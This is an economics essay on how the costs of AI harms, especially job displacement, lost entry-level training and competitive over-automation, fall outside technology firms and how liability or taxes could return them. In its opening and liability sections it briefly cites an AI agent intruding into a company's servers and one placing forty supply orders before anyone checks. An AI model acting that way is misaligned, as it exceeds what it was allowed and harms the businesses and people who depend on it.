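# Who Pays for the Harm and Disruption AI Causes: How Costs Leave Technology Firms and How Law Could Return Them

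## What it means to shift a cost onto someone else

Artificial intelligence (AI) earns money for the firms that build and use it, but it also causes losses, many of which fall on people outside those firms. An office worker loses a job to software. A volunteer who looks after a free software project spends evenings sorting machine-written bug reports. An AI agent (a system that takes actions, such as using websites or running code) gets into a company's servers. A household's electricity bill goes up after a data centre opens nearby. People have long asked whether a firm should bear the losses it causes others, and the main ideas for answering that question come from arguments about factory smoke, noisy machinery and straying cattle.

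The developer is the firm that builds an AI model, and the deployer is the firm or person that puts the model to use. One company can be both. A third party is someone who is affected by the system but did not make, sell or use it. The company with the intruder in its servers is plainly a third party. The office worker is harder to classify, because the worker had a contract with the firm that brought in the software.

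These cases all involve externalities, which are costs or benefits of an activity that fall on people who had no say in it and that the actor does not pay for or get paid for. Pollution is the textbook case. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling 2010), written for the International Monetary Fund, explains that a polluter counts its own production costs but not the neighbours' medical bills or the tourist trade lost to dirty air. Production therefore looks cheaper than it is, and the factory makes too much. Internalising a cost means making whoever causes it bear it, so that they take it into account in their decisions.

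Suppose a firm is about to release an AI product and can first run a check that costs $1 million. Skipping the check saves the firm that money, but the product goes out with a fault that costs people unconnected to the firm a total of $1.5 million. Together, the firm and these outsiders are $0.5 million worse off.

### Losses that only look like shifted costs

If the firm had explained the fault to the outsiders beforehand and paid them 1.6 million to accept it, they would suffer the same damage, but the firm would have shifted no cost, because it would have bought their consent. A firm that had to buy consent would run the check instead, because the check is cheaper. A worker who takes a dangerous job for higher pay is in a similar position to the paid outsiders, provided he or she understood the danger and could have turned the job down. Much of the argument about AI products and their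 users is about whether those two conditions hold.

A rival's lost sales are different. If a competitor loses 1.5 million in revenue because customers prefer the firm's product, the competitor had no say and gets no compensation, but the customers are better off and their money has gone elsewhere without being wasted. Economists call this a pecuniary externality, a loss or gain that reaches others only through changed prices or wages. For example, when city-dwellers buy second homes in a village, they push up house prices, which hurts young families looking to buy and helps people who are selling. Charging firms for every such effect would mean charging them for competing.

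Lists of AI harms often mix externalities with pecuniary effects, which work only through prices. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the example of an AI agent that orders supplies for a manufacturer and places forty orders before anyone looks. It counts among the affected parties a rival, whose revenue changes, and the manufacturer's workers, who face a risk if the supplies matter for safety. On the definitions here, the workers' risk is a full externality and the change in the rival's revenue is pecuniary. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) treats higher electricity bills near data centres as an externality. However, a bill that rises only because more customers want power is a price effect, while one that rises because a utility spreads the cost of unused capacity over households is much closer to a shifted cost. Layoffs are the most disputed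 case, since a lost wage is also partly a price effect. Faivre and Cen write that labour substitution is "not itself an externality", though its effects on public budgets may be.

A pure transfer harms one party exactly as much as it helps another. If the fault in the product only moved 1.0 million of the outsiders' money to the firm's account, total wealth would not change. A court might well order the money returned on grounds of justice, but there would be no waste to prevent. The skipped check is part transfer and part waste, because the outsiders lose 1.5 million and the firm gains only 1.0 million of it, while the other 0.5 million is lost. A good deal of the disagreement over AI costs arises because people who care mainly about efficiency look at the 0.5 million, while people who care about fairness look at the whole 1.5 million.

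### The skipped check under different rules

If nothing makes the firm pay for the harm, it skips the check, even without malice. In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the origin of the modern treatment of externalities, Pigou observed that industrialists generally attend to the private product of their operations and not the social product. He had in mind cases where person A, while doing paid work for person B, incidentally harms others who cannot enforce compensation. One example was factory smoke, whose costs included damaged buildings and vegetables, extra laundry and extra artificial light.

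If the firm instead owes damages for the whole loss, skipping the checks costs it 1.5 million and checking costs 1.0 million, so it checks, and no victim has to sue. The law can impose such a duty in several ways. Negligence makes people liable only if they failed to take reasonable care. Product liability makes a maker liable for harm caused by a defective product. Strict liability makes whoever caused the harm pay even if they took reasonable care.

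The firm takes the precaution only if it expects to pay all or most of the loss, and in this example the break-even point is two-thirds. If only half the loss leads to successful claims, skipping the precaution costs the firm 0.75 million, so it skips it. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998), in a survey of the economics of liability, list reasons why injurers expect to pay only a fraction: nobody identifies them, the damage exceeds their wealth, insurance already covers the victims, or the loss is spread so thinly that no one sues. One remedy is to increase the awards. If half the victims recover, doubling their damages restores the full 1.5 million. Damages beyond the victim's loss, which courts award to punish or deter, are called punitive damages.

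Pigou proposed a corrective tax, also called a Pigouvian tax, set equal to the harm an activity does to others. If the firm is taxed 1.5 million for releasing the product unchecked, it will run the check, just as it would under full damages, and no victim has to find a lawyer. But the tax authority has to know the size of the harm. If it sets the tax at 0.8 million, the firm will pay the tax and skip the check. The 0.8 million then goes to the treasury, and the outsiders are still out 1.5 million. Faivre and Cen point out that tax revenue does not reach the people harmed unless a statute directs it to them. They also note that a firm may recover a tax from its customers through higher prices, but they argue that this is less of a defect than it sounds, because a more expensive product sells less and so does less damage.

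The economist Ronald Coase rejected this approach in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). He argued that when A harms B, it is a mistake to ask only how the state should restrain A, because restraining A would harm A in turn. When a confectioner's machinery disturbed the doctor next door, protecting the doctor meant hurting the confectioner, so Coase asked which harm was more serious. In the same way, protecting the outsiders from the fault costs the firm 1.0 million, which is worth spending here because 1.5 million is at stake.

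Coase then showed that, if bargaining cost nothing, the parties would reach the better result whatever the law was. If the firm has no legal duty, the outsiders would pay up to 1.5 million to have the check done and the firm would accept anything above 1.0 million, so they might settle on 1.2 million. If the firm is liable, it runs the check at its own expense. The check happens either way, and the law determines only who pays for it.

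Coase's example was a cattle-raiser whose third steer would trample 3 dollars' worth of a neighbour's crops. If the cattle-raiser is liable, he pays the neighbour 3 dollars for the damage. If he is not, keeping the steer means giving up the 3 dollars the neighbour would have paid him to stop at two. The third steer costs him the same in both cases, so the herd ends up the same size.

Set side by side, the outcomes for the skipped check are these, in millions of dollars:

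| Rule | What the firm does | Firm bears | Outsiders bear | Treasury receives | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability, no bargain | Skips | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Full damages | Checks | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Damages for half the loss | Skips | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Tax of 1.5 | Checks | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Tax of 0.8 | Skips | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| No liability, costless bargain at 1.2 | Checks | Gains 0.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.0 |

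Coase spent much of the article on the costs of bargaining. Someone has to find the people to deal with, contact them, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps it. Suppose the 1.5 million dollar loss is spread over 15,000 people who lose 100 dollars each. The bargain is worth 0.5 million dollars in total, or about 33 dollars for each of them. If finding, persuading and collecting from each person costs more than that, no bargain takes place. Each person also has a reason to let the others pay. Helbling adds that neither side may know much more than the other, a condition that is hard to meet here. Only the firm knows whether it ran the check, and most of the people at risk have never heard of the product.

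So where AI harms scattered strangers, the loss will mostly stay wherever the law first puts it. Coase accepted this, and allowed that government rules might do better than the market when a nuisance such as smoke affects many people. But officials make mistakes and rules have costs, so he thought it would commonly be cheapest to leave a harm alone. His position is more qualified than the slogan that private bargaining solves everything.

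If bargaining fails, somebody has to decide who bears the loss. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed in 1970 that it should be whoever could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost, whom Schäfer and Schönenberger call the "cheapest cost avoider". This may not be the firm. If the 15,000 outsiders could have protected themselves by changing a setting, for 0.2 million in total, then making the firm liable leads it to spend 1.0 million on a check when a 0.2 million precaution would have been enough. If a deployer could have caught the fault for 0.4 million before switching the product on, the deployer should bear the loss.

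With AI, the choice is usually between the developer and the deployer, because a stranger who does not know a system exists can seldom do much to prevent the harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports a growing consensus among scholars, subject to a range of caveats, that developers are the cheapest avoiders, but it does not argue the point itself. Lawmakers can also hold both responsible. A 2026 Colorado law, described in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault, but only in discrimination cases over important decisions that automated systems materially influenced.

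### Compensation that could happen and compensation that does

If the outsiders in the example lost 0.6 million instead of 1.5 million when the firm skipped its 1.0 million check, skipping would be cheaper for everyone taken together. A liable firm would skip the check, pay the outsiders 0.6 million to cover their loss, and keep the remaining 0.4 million. Without liability, the firm would keep the full 1.0 million and leave the outsiders 0.6 million poorer. Skipping saves 0.4 million overall in both cases, so someone comparing only the totals would approve of it whether or not the outsiders were compensated.

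Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks gave economists a formal version of this judgement in 1939. Feldman's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* explains that their test counts a change as an improvement if the gainers could compensate the losers and remain better off, whether or not they actually do. Kaldor's example was the 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, England's restrictions on imported grain. Repeal hurt landowners and helped people who bought bread. For Kaldor, whether to compensate the landowners was "a political question" on which an economist as such had no opinion to offer. Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that the test also has a technical flaw. When a change yields more of one good and less of another, the test can count the change as an improvement and then, once it has happened, count undoing it as an improvement too.

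This matters because the usual case for AI is about totals. The technology may add more than it destroys and still leave a laid-off translator with nothing. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications*, the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz write that progress can always leave everybody better off if markets are perfect and redistribution is costless, and that the same holds if redistribution costs little enough. If it costs too much, compensating the losers may be impossible, and they will rationally oppose the progress. A later paper by the two, *Steering Technological Progress* (2026), finds that influencing which technologies firms develop brings larger benefits when the social safety net is less efficient. On this view, the mere possibility of compensation is a poor reason to leave the direction of technology to the firms.

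### Five routes by which a cost leaves a firm

Firms avoid the costs of harm they cause in a few common ways: the law imposes no duty, a contract passes the cost on, the victim cannot prove the cause, the firm cannot pay, or a public budget absorbs the loss. Several of these can apply to the same harm.

The simplest way to shift a cost is to cause a loss that the law imposes no duty to prevent or compensate. Coase cites an English case of the 1860s, *Webb v. Bird*, in which the judges held that a man could lawfully build a schoolhouse so close to a windmill that it blocked the wind, so the miller bore the loss. Courts sometimes leave such gaps on purpose. An eighteenth-century judge refused to protect householders' views from new buildings because otherwise "there could be no great towns". Faivre and Cen describe what may be a modern equivalent. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by authors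 against the AI developer Anthropic, the court held that training a model on copyrighted books was fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. Faivre and Cen argue that even where training is lawful, creators go unpaid while AI systems produce work that competes with theirs.

Contracts move costs between parties who have dealt with each other. A developer's terms may require the deployer to cover any claims, or a notice may tell users to check the output themselves. In *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) object to the notice beneath OpenAI's chatbot, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info", because it leaves users to verify the output while the chatbot's confident tone discourages them from doing so. One reply is that users can weigh the warning against what the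 service costs them, and that some, such as lawyers, have a professional duty to check anyway, a duty Maitra and colleagues accept. This reply is weaker for people who never agreed to any terms. As Pigou saw, two parties cannot fix a harm to someone else by changing the contract between them.

Responsibility for harm is harder to prove with AI than with smoke. London Business School's *The governance gap at the heart of the AI boom*, by Ioannis Ioannou, uses the example of McKinsey, a consultancy that runs 20,000 AI agents alongside 40,000 employees. If that eventually leads to fewer openings for junior staff, the responsible party might be the company that built the tools, McKinsey, or the clients who wanted the savings. Even when a single system did the damage, someone must be able to show what it did. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats a record linking an agent's decisions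 to its actions as necessary for any liability rule to work. The developer or deployer often holds that record, and *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that courts should not treat missing evidence as neutral when that firm controlled the logging.

A firm may also lack the money to pay a judgment. If the firm in the example has only $0.4 million in assets, a court can take at most $0.4 million from it, so the threat of a $1.5 million judgment will not persuade it to spend $1.0 million on a check. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof.

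Finally, the state may bear the cost. A firm that replaces staff with software stops paying payroll tax on their wages, and Faivre and Cen point out that governments then collect less revenue just as they spend more on unemployment benefits and retraining. Victims whom social insurance has already fully compensated have little reason to sue, as Schäfer and Schönenberger observe, so the firm may never learn of the loss. Governments have sometimes charged such costs to those responsible. Pigou records that under Britain's early National Insurance Act, when a district had an exceptionally high rate of sickness, the authorities could charge the extra expense to employers, local councils or water companies whose neglect had caused it.

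## Displaced workers: what a lost job costs and who pays it

Suppose an office worker earns $60,000 a year, and the employer replaces the worker with software that does the same work for $40,000 and keeps the difference. The worker loses income, as a shopkeeper does when customers move to a cheaper shop. Economists treat the shopkeeper's loss as a pecuniary externality, which nobody has to compensate. If a layoff causes the same kind of loss, fairness may still be a reason to help the worker, but there is no waste for a tax or a lawsuit to prevent.

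### The case that a layoff is a price effect

The argument starts from the employer's freedom to buy less labour when something cheaper is available. Most American workers can quit at short notice, and most employers can dismiss them just as easily. Both sides know this when they sign, and jobs known to be insecure have to pay more to attract workers. On this view, workers accepted the risk and were compensated for it.

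Part of the $60,000 wage now goes to the software's maker, and the rest reaches customers through lower prices, owners as profit or other staff as pay. If the labour market works well, the old wage was only the going rate for what the worker can do, so the next employer pays about the same. The economy then gets the worker's output in the new job as well as the software's.

Defenders of this view can add that hiring has side effects too. A firm that takes on a thousand people in a small town pushes up wages there, and nobody pays the firm for that. Charging firms for the jobs they end without crediting them for the jobs they create would be lopsided. History also supports their case. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that competing firms automate more than is good for them, but even they accept that new tasks and occupations have mostly made up for the ones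 machines took over.

### Where the argument fails

Workers can demand higher pay for a risk only if they can see it coming. Someone who trained as a translator in 2010 could not have asked for extra pay to cover the risk from the language models of the 2020s.

The worker also cannot insure against the loss. An insurer would struggle to tell people whose occupation had shrunk from people who had stopped looking for work, and those who expected to lose their jobs would be the first to buy a policy. This matters because price effects cancel out only if a dollar means as much to the person who loses it as to the person who gains it, which would be roughly true if workers had good insurance. Without it, the layoff takes money from someone who may now miss a mortgage payment and gives it to customers who save a few cents each.

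Displaced workers who could borrow against future pay could spend a year retraining. Banks seldom lend against a job the borrower does not yet have, so many workers take the first job on offer. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite Beraja and Zorzi (2025), who show that automation is inefficient when displaced workers face such limits on borrowing, because firms ignore the hardship they cause while workers move to new jobs.

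The old wage may also have been above the going rate. Suppose the old job paid $60,000 and the worker's best alternative pays $45,000. Economists call the $15,000 gap a rent, meaning pay above what it would take to keep the person from leaving. Unions can win rents, and some employers pay them to keep staff loyal. If software now does the job for $50,000, the firm saves $10,000 and the worker loses $15,000. The economy spends $50,000 on software to free a worker whose other work is worth $45,000, so it is $5,000 worse off. Acemoglu and Restrepo, whom Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also cite, argue that firms may disproportionately automate high-rent tasks like this one. The objection weakens as AI gets cheaper. If the software costs $40,000, replacing the worker leaves the economy $5,000 better off, but the worker still loses $15,000.

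Layoffs can also reduce public revenue. In the United States, employer and employee each pay half of a 15.3 per cent payroll tax on wages, which funds Social Security pensions and the Medicare health programme. On a $60,000 wage, the tax is $9,180 a year. Including its half, the firm pays $64,590 a year for the worker, while software carries no such tax. Replacing the worker with software at $62,000 a year would save the firm $2,590 a year and cost the public $9,180 for every year the worker earned nothing. Taxpayers had no say in the layoff and no contract with the firm, so this part of the loss is an externality even on a strict definition.

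### A ledger for one worker

Suppose the worker on $60,000 is out of work for six months. The firm pays one month's wages as severance, which US federal law does not require. The state pays unemployment benefit of $450 a week for 26 weeks. Real benefits vary a good deal by state, and many are lower. The software costs $20,000 for the half-year. Leaving out income tax and the payroll tax on severance, the six months look like this:

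| Entry | Firm | Worker | Public purse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages and payroll tax that stop | +$32,295 | −$27,705 | −$4,590 |
| Severance | −$5,000 | +$5,000 | 0 |
| Unemployment benefit | 0 | +$11,700 | −$11,700 |
| Software | −$20,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Balance | +$7,295 | −$11,005 | −$16,290 |

In these months the public loses more than the worker does, but two things reduce its loss. American employers fund unemployment benefits through a separate tax whose rate depends partly on their past layoffs, so the firm may end up paying some of the $11,700. And because the worker pays in less, the government will owe a slightly smaller pension, which shifts part of the public's loss onto the worker.

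The three balances add up to a loss of $20,000, which is the price of the software. Every other line is a transfer from one party to another. The economy has wasted half a year of the worker's time, since the $20,000 bought software to do work that an idle person could have done.

The economy starts to gain if the worker then finds a job at $45,000 and produces just enough to cover the new employer's cost, about $48,400 with payroll tax. The old firm gains $24,590 a year after paying for the software, the worker loses $13,853 a year after payroll tax, and the public loses $2,295 a year. The net gain to the economy is about $8,400 a year. At that rate, the economy takes almost three years from the layoff to recover what it lost during the idle months, while the firm recovered its severance payment in under three months.

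So a layoff that benefits the economy in the long run can still come too early or too abruptly, because the firm does not count the time the worker spends out of work. It can also leave the worker permanently poorer. Myers West, in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, told the US Senate's banking committee that the American people were bearing all of AI's downside risks, including job loss. The ledger supports this claim for the first six months. In later years, some of the firm's gain should reach the public as lower prices, and how much will depend on the competition the firm faces.

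### What displaced workers earn afterwards

The drop to $45,000 is based on *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993), which followed long-serving Pennsylvania workers who left struggling firms and found lasting losses that averaged 25 per cent a year. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) added up the losses of American men over the years after a mass layoff, discounting later years. Men lost 1.4 years of their old earnings if national unemployment was below 6 per cent when they lost their jobs, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 per cent. For the worker on $60,000, those losses would be $84,000 and $168,000, far more than most severance payments. Both studies are about workers with several years in the job, who have the most to lose, and neither is about AI.

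The latest official figures cover displacement from every cause. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026), from 2023 to 2025, 3.3 million Americans lost jobs they had held for at least three years because a workplace closed or moved, work ran short or the employer abolished the position. By January 2026, 66.1 per cent of them were working again, about the same share as in the survey two years earlier. But among those who went from one full-time job to another, about 49 per cent earned at least as much as before, down from about 62 per cent in the earlier survey.

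*Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Goldman Sachs's finding that people who had lost AI-exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer to find work than people who had lost other kinds of job. They were also roughly 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. Returning to full-time work took about five extra weeks for people aged 35 and over and about three for younger people. The comparison group had also lost their jobs, so these delays are in addition to those that usually follow a job loss. Goldman's economists compared this pattern with individual records going back to 1979, in which people who lost work to technology had slower earnings growth for years than other displaced workers. Young, urban and college-educated workers lost about half as much over ten years as the rest.

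A lost job costs the worker about twice as much in a recession, on Davis and von Wachter's figures, and the firm does not pay the difference. Yet Goldman's Joseph Briggs found that companies have historically saved their automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Managers have reasons to wait, since in a downturn sales are falling anyway and staff and the press expect cuts. In November 2026 Goldman expected a job market with little hiring and little firing to last another year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). If the historical pattern and the forecast both hold, the small number of layoffs so far is weak evidence about how many will follow.

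### What AI has done to employment so far

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a closely watched Stanford study, uses payroll records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms employing more than 26 million Americans. It follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, and sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do.

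Across all ages, they found no sign of widespread job loss. Employment rose about 6 per cent from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and grew about 10 per cent in the other three. For every 100 young workers each set of occupations had at the start, the exposed set now has 89 and the rest have 110, a shortfall of 19 per cent. The shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

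The fall in young workers' employment came from reduced hiring rather than dismissals. Since 2022 young workers have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and this drop was at least as large in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed, but hiring fell further. The employment losses were also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do a task outright rather than to help them with it, a distinction based on Anthropic's records of how people use its Claude models.

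The economists acknowledge weaknesses in the study. The employment gap for young workers between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations is about 18 percentage points, but it shrinks to 9 when they allow for how many people in each occupation went to college. In a second sample of firms, followed from 2021, the same adjustment shrinks the gap from 19 points to 6, which is too small to tell apart from zero. They note that this is hard to interpret because education may be the real cause, or AI may act through it, since language models are good at what colleges teach. Some of the divergence also began before ChatGPT, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, their summary of the revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) describe the results as patterns, not as estimates of what AI caused.

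Fortune (2026) reported that Google economists blamed the gap on higher interest rates, and that other critics pointed to remote work, the pandemic and overhiring by technology firms. The interest-rate explanation fits the evidence poorly. The gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and allowing for each occupation's sensitivity to rates leaves the 18-point estimate almost unchanged in the main sample. The gap also remains when technology firms are left out.

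Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records and found no significant effect on earnings or hours. Those surveys date from 2023 and 2024, and AI has improved a great deal since. In a 2026 survey of nearly 1,500 American executives by the Strada Institute for the Future of Work, 46 per cent of employers that had at least explored AI said they had increased entry-level hiring in 2025 and 13 per cent said they had cut it, according to the Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026). Those figures count employers, not jobs, so total entry-level hiring could still have fallen if a few large firms cut deeply. However, other researchers have found similar declines in the hiring of exposed young workers in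 the United States and Britain, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute. Goldman found no economy-wide link between AI exposure and jobs in late 2025, Fortune (2025) reported. A year later its economists found that industries with more AI had weaker payroll growth and higher unemployment, and called the relationship statistically significant.

The largest figure in circulation is 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs. It comes from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US. The report extends the 2005 to 2019 trend in white-collar employment, which leads to about 33.4 million jobs, and compares it with the actual number, about 31.9 million. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the researchers attribute the gap to people whom firms never hired, though they say that higher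 interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree may account for part of it. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, so more than half the gap is growth that did not happen, and that part depends on assuming the old trend would have continued. Weak demand is an unlikely explanation because output in these industries has kept growing (Axios, *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy*, 2026), but leaner management would produce the same pattern as AI.

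If the missing workers are mostly people who were never hired, the ledger above doesn't apply to them. A graduate who never gets a first job receives no severance and, without a work record, usually no unemployment benefit. *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors since 2022 are ending up* (Gioino, 2026) describes such graduates settling for lower-paid work in shops and restaurants. They agreed to nothing, since they never had a contract. But the pecuniary argument is also strongest here, because the firm only declined to buy labor, which no court treats as a wrong.

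### Counting layoffs by the reasons employers give

Goldman also keeps a running count of layoffs that companies blame on AI. The count was 208,000 for May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That total is small compared with the 7.4 million Americans who lost jobs, however long they had held them, between 2023 and 2025.

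The count includes only cuts that a company announced and attributed to AI, so it leaves out hiring freezes, vacancies that nobody advertised and teams that shrank as people left. The Stanford economists found that firms adjust mainly by hiring less, so the count may miss AI's largest effect. A company may also prefer not to mention AI, to avoid a fight with its staff.

It also includes layoffs that AI did not cause. Blaming AI sounds better to investors than admitting to weak sales or too much hiring. Some firms cut staff to pay for AI, not because AI does the work. Andy Challenger, whose outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks announced layoffs, said in April 2026 that the money for the jobs was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing them. The worker loses the same amount either way, but a tax on automation would not apply to such a layoff because the firm did not automate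 the work.

The reasons employers give for job cuts vary widely from month to month. They cited AI for 38,579 cuts in May 2026 but 1,265 in October, a 97 per cent drop too large to reflect a change in the software's ability to replace people. A few large announcements can swing a single month's figure, and "market and economic conditions" has since overtaken AI as the reason employers give most often for the year's cuts.

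Goldman's economists also estimate that construction jobs exposed to data centres are 319,000 above their normal trend since 2022. Subtracting the 208,000 from this figure wouldn't show that AI has created more jobs than it has destroyed, because the 208,000 is a tally of announcements and the 319,000 is an estimated departure from a trend. Construction jobs also end when the building is finished. Fortune (2026) cites an estimate by the American Edge Project, an advocacy group, that puts the data-centre boom at 4.7 million temporary construction jobs and only about 697,000 permanent positions. The construction jobs matter for AI's total effect on employment, but a customer-service agent who loses work in Ohio gets nothing from an electrician's wages in Louisiana.

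Goldman uses a model to estimate the total effect. In June 2026 it put the net drag at about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries AI affects, roughly double the average rate of announced layoffs. Fortune (2026) had reported in April that such figures were inferred, not counted, and that Goldman's economists thought the true overall effect was probably smaller, because their method did not fully capture hiring for data centres or the extra demand from lower prices.

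### Who trains the next experienced worker

Entry-level jobs traditionally provide training as well as getting work done, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. The routine work has usually paid for the training. A junior accountant who reconciles invoices all day is useful from the first month and learns the trade along the way.

AI separates training from the routine work that used to pay for it. Suppose a junior paid $60,000 a year used to do routine work worth the same amount, so training them cost the firm nothing extra. If software now does that work for $20,000, hiring the junior costs $40,000 a year more than using the software, or $120,000 over a three-year apprenticeship. Suppose also that a trained person brings whoever employs them $200,000 more than they cost over the following years. The training is worth more than it costs. But if half of all trained people leave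 for a competitor, the firm that trained them can expect only $100,000 back per person, so it stops hiring juniors. Its competitors make the same calculation. Every firm then plans to recruit experienced people from the others, and over time there are fewer to recruit.

The classic reply, which the economist Gary Becker made in the 1960s, is that workers should pay for skills they can take elsewhere by accepting lower wages while they learn. Then no firm loses when a trained employee leaves, and no cost shifts to anyone. In this example the junior would have to work for $20,000 a year. Few people could live on that for three years, hardly any lender would cover the difference, and in many American states it would be below the minimum wage for a full-time job. The lack of credit that undermines the standard argument about layoffs therefore undermines this one too.

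There are signs that entry-level hiring is shrinking, but they do not isolate AI's effect. Irwin and Brown report that in industries where AI is widespread, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while it barely changed across the whole economy. According to figures from the investment firm SignalFire, cited by Minnesota's careers service, CareerForce, new graduates make up 7 per cent of hires at the largest technology companies, down from 15 per cent before the pandemic. That comparison begins before ChatGPT was released.

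How much this will cost depends on whether firms still need experienced people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers have lost ground in occupations that rely on knowledge that can be written down in a textbook. Employment of experienced workers has grown faster where the job depends on judgement learned through practice. If that judgement stays scarce, firms that stopped hiring juniors in the mid-2020s will run short of senior staff in the 2030s. If AI can supply it too, there will be no shortage, and the people who trained for it will lose out. Beginners might also learn faster with AI than they did through routine work, which would lower the $120,000 and lead some firms to hire them again.

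Unlike a layoff, this loss has no date and no identifiable victim. Ioannou of London Business School compares it with pollution. Smog and oil slicks eventually forced governments to act, but he argues that the social harms of technology build up too slowly to provoke the same response. He suggests that firms should estimate, before deploying AI, how it will affect junior hiring in five years' time. Even if a firm does this, most of the cost will fall on its competitors and on people it never hired.

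## Do competing firms automate more than is good for them?

When a firm replaces workers with software, those workers spend less, and some of the lost sales would have gone to the firm's competitors. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that competing firms will therefore replace more workers than is good for their own shareholders, even if every firm can foresee the result. Most arguments for taxing automation involve a sacrifice by owners for the sake of workers, but if this one is right, automating less would benefit both.

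### The model, step by step

In a simple model, a sector has N firms of equal size, each with the same number of tasks. A worker does a task for $100 and AI does it for $30, so replacing the worker gives a saving, s, of $70. Firms automate the easiest tasks first, and each further task costs more to integrate because the firm has to rebuild more of its work around the software. The parameter k sets how quickly this cost rises. If k is $100, the task at the 35 per cent mark costs $35 to integrate and the task at the 63 per cent mark costs $63.

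The worker gets 30 per cent of the lost income back, through a new job or benefits, and so is $70 poorer. Workers spend half their income on the sector's products, so the sector loses $35 of sales for each task it automates. This demand lost per task, l, equals the wage, times the share of lost income that is not replaced, times the share of income spent in the sector.

The firms sell at one price and split the sector's revenue evenly. With five firms, the one that laid off the worker keeps the whole $70 saving but loses only $7 in sales, while its four rivals together lose the other $28.

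A firm keeps automating until the next task costs as much to integrate as it brings in. Each task brings a single firm $63, which is $70 minus its $7 share of the lost sales, so it stops at 63 per cent of tasks. If the five firms decided together, they would count the full $35 of lost sales and stop at 35 per cent.

| Quantity | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rate each firm chooses | (s − l/N)/k | 63% |
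| Rate that gives the highest joint profit | (s − l)/k | 35% |
| Gap between them | l(1 − 1/N)/k | 28 points |
| Corrective tax per automated task | l(1 − 1/N) | $28 |

At 63 per cent automation, profit per task position is about $2.20 higher than with no automation. At 35 per cent, it would be about $6.10 higher. Workers are also worse off at the higher rate, because their income per position falls from $100 to about $56 rather than to about $76.

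Suppose all five firms have automated 35 per cent of positions and one of them raises its share to 63 per cent. It gains about $3.90 per position and costs its rivals about $7.80 between them. Its gain is the same whatever the rivals do, so each firm takes the step, and each ends up $3.90 worse off than if all had held back. Firms do this even if they foresee the result, because a firm that holds back alone still loses the sales its rivals destroy. Ganz (2026), in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I*, sees in this Marx's idea of coercive competition, in which rivalry forces each firm into steps that undermine the market they all need.

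The firms in this example still profit from AI. If it cost $40 a task, however, they would automate 53 per cent of tasks and earn about 80 cents less per position than they would without it. AI that is only moderately cheaper than people is more likely to reduce profits, because the saving is smaller and the lost sales are the same.

### Why competition and better AI make it worse

A monopolist bears all $35 of the lost sales, so it stops at automating 35 per cent of tasks without any tax. Two firms would automate about 53 per cent, and twenty would automate 68 per cent and keep a gain of only 60 cents per position. In the model, over-automation is therefore a greater danger in sectors with many small firms than in those that a few technology companies dominate. But the monopolist's level of automation is right only for its own profit. Like the five firms, it ignores what workers lose beyond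 their spending in its shops.

If AI only gets cheaper, the share of tasks firms automate and the jointly best share rise by the same amount, so the gap stays at 28 points. If AI also does more work per task, a firm that automates more tasks than its rivals can produce more and take a larger share of the sector's revenue. Every firm tries this, so the gains in market share cancel out. Suppose AI does a tenth more work per task than a person and revenue is about $100 per position. Firms would then automate about 70 per cent of tasks, the jointly best share would stay at 35 per cent, and the $28 tax would be too small.

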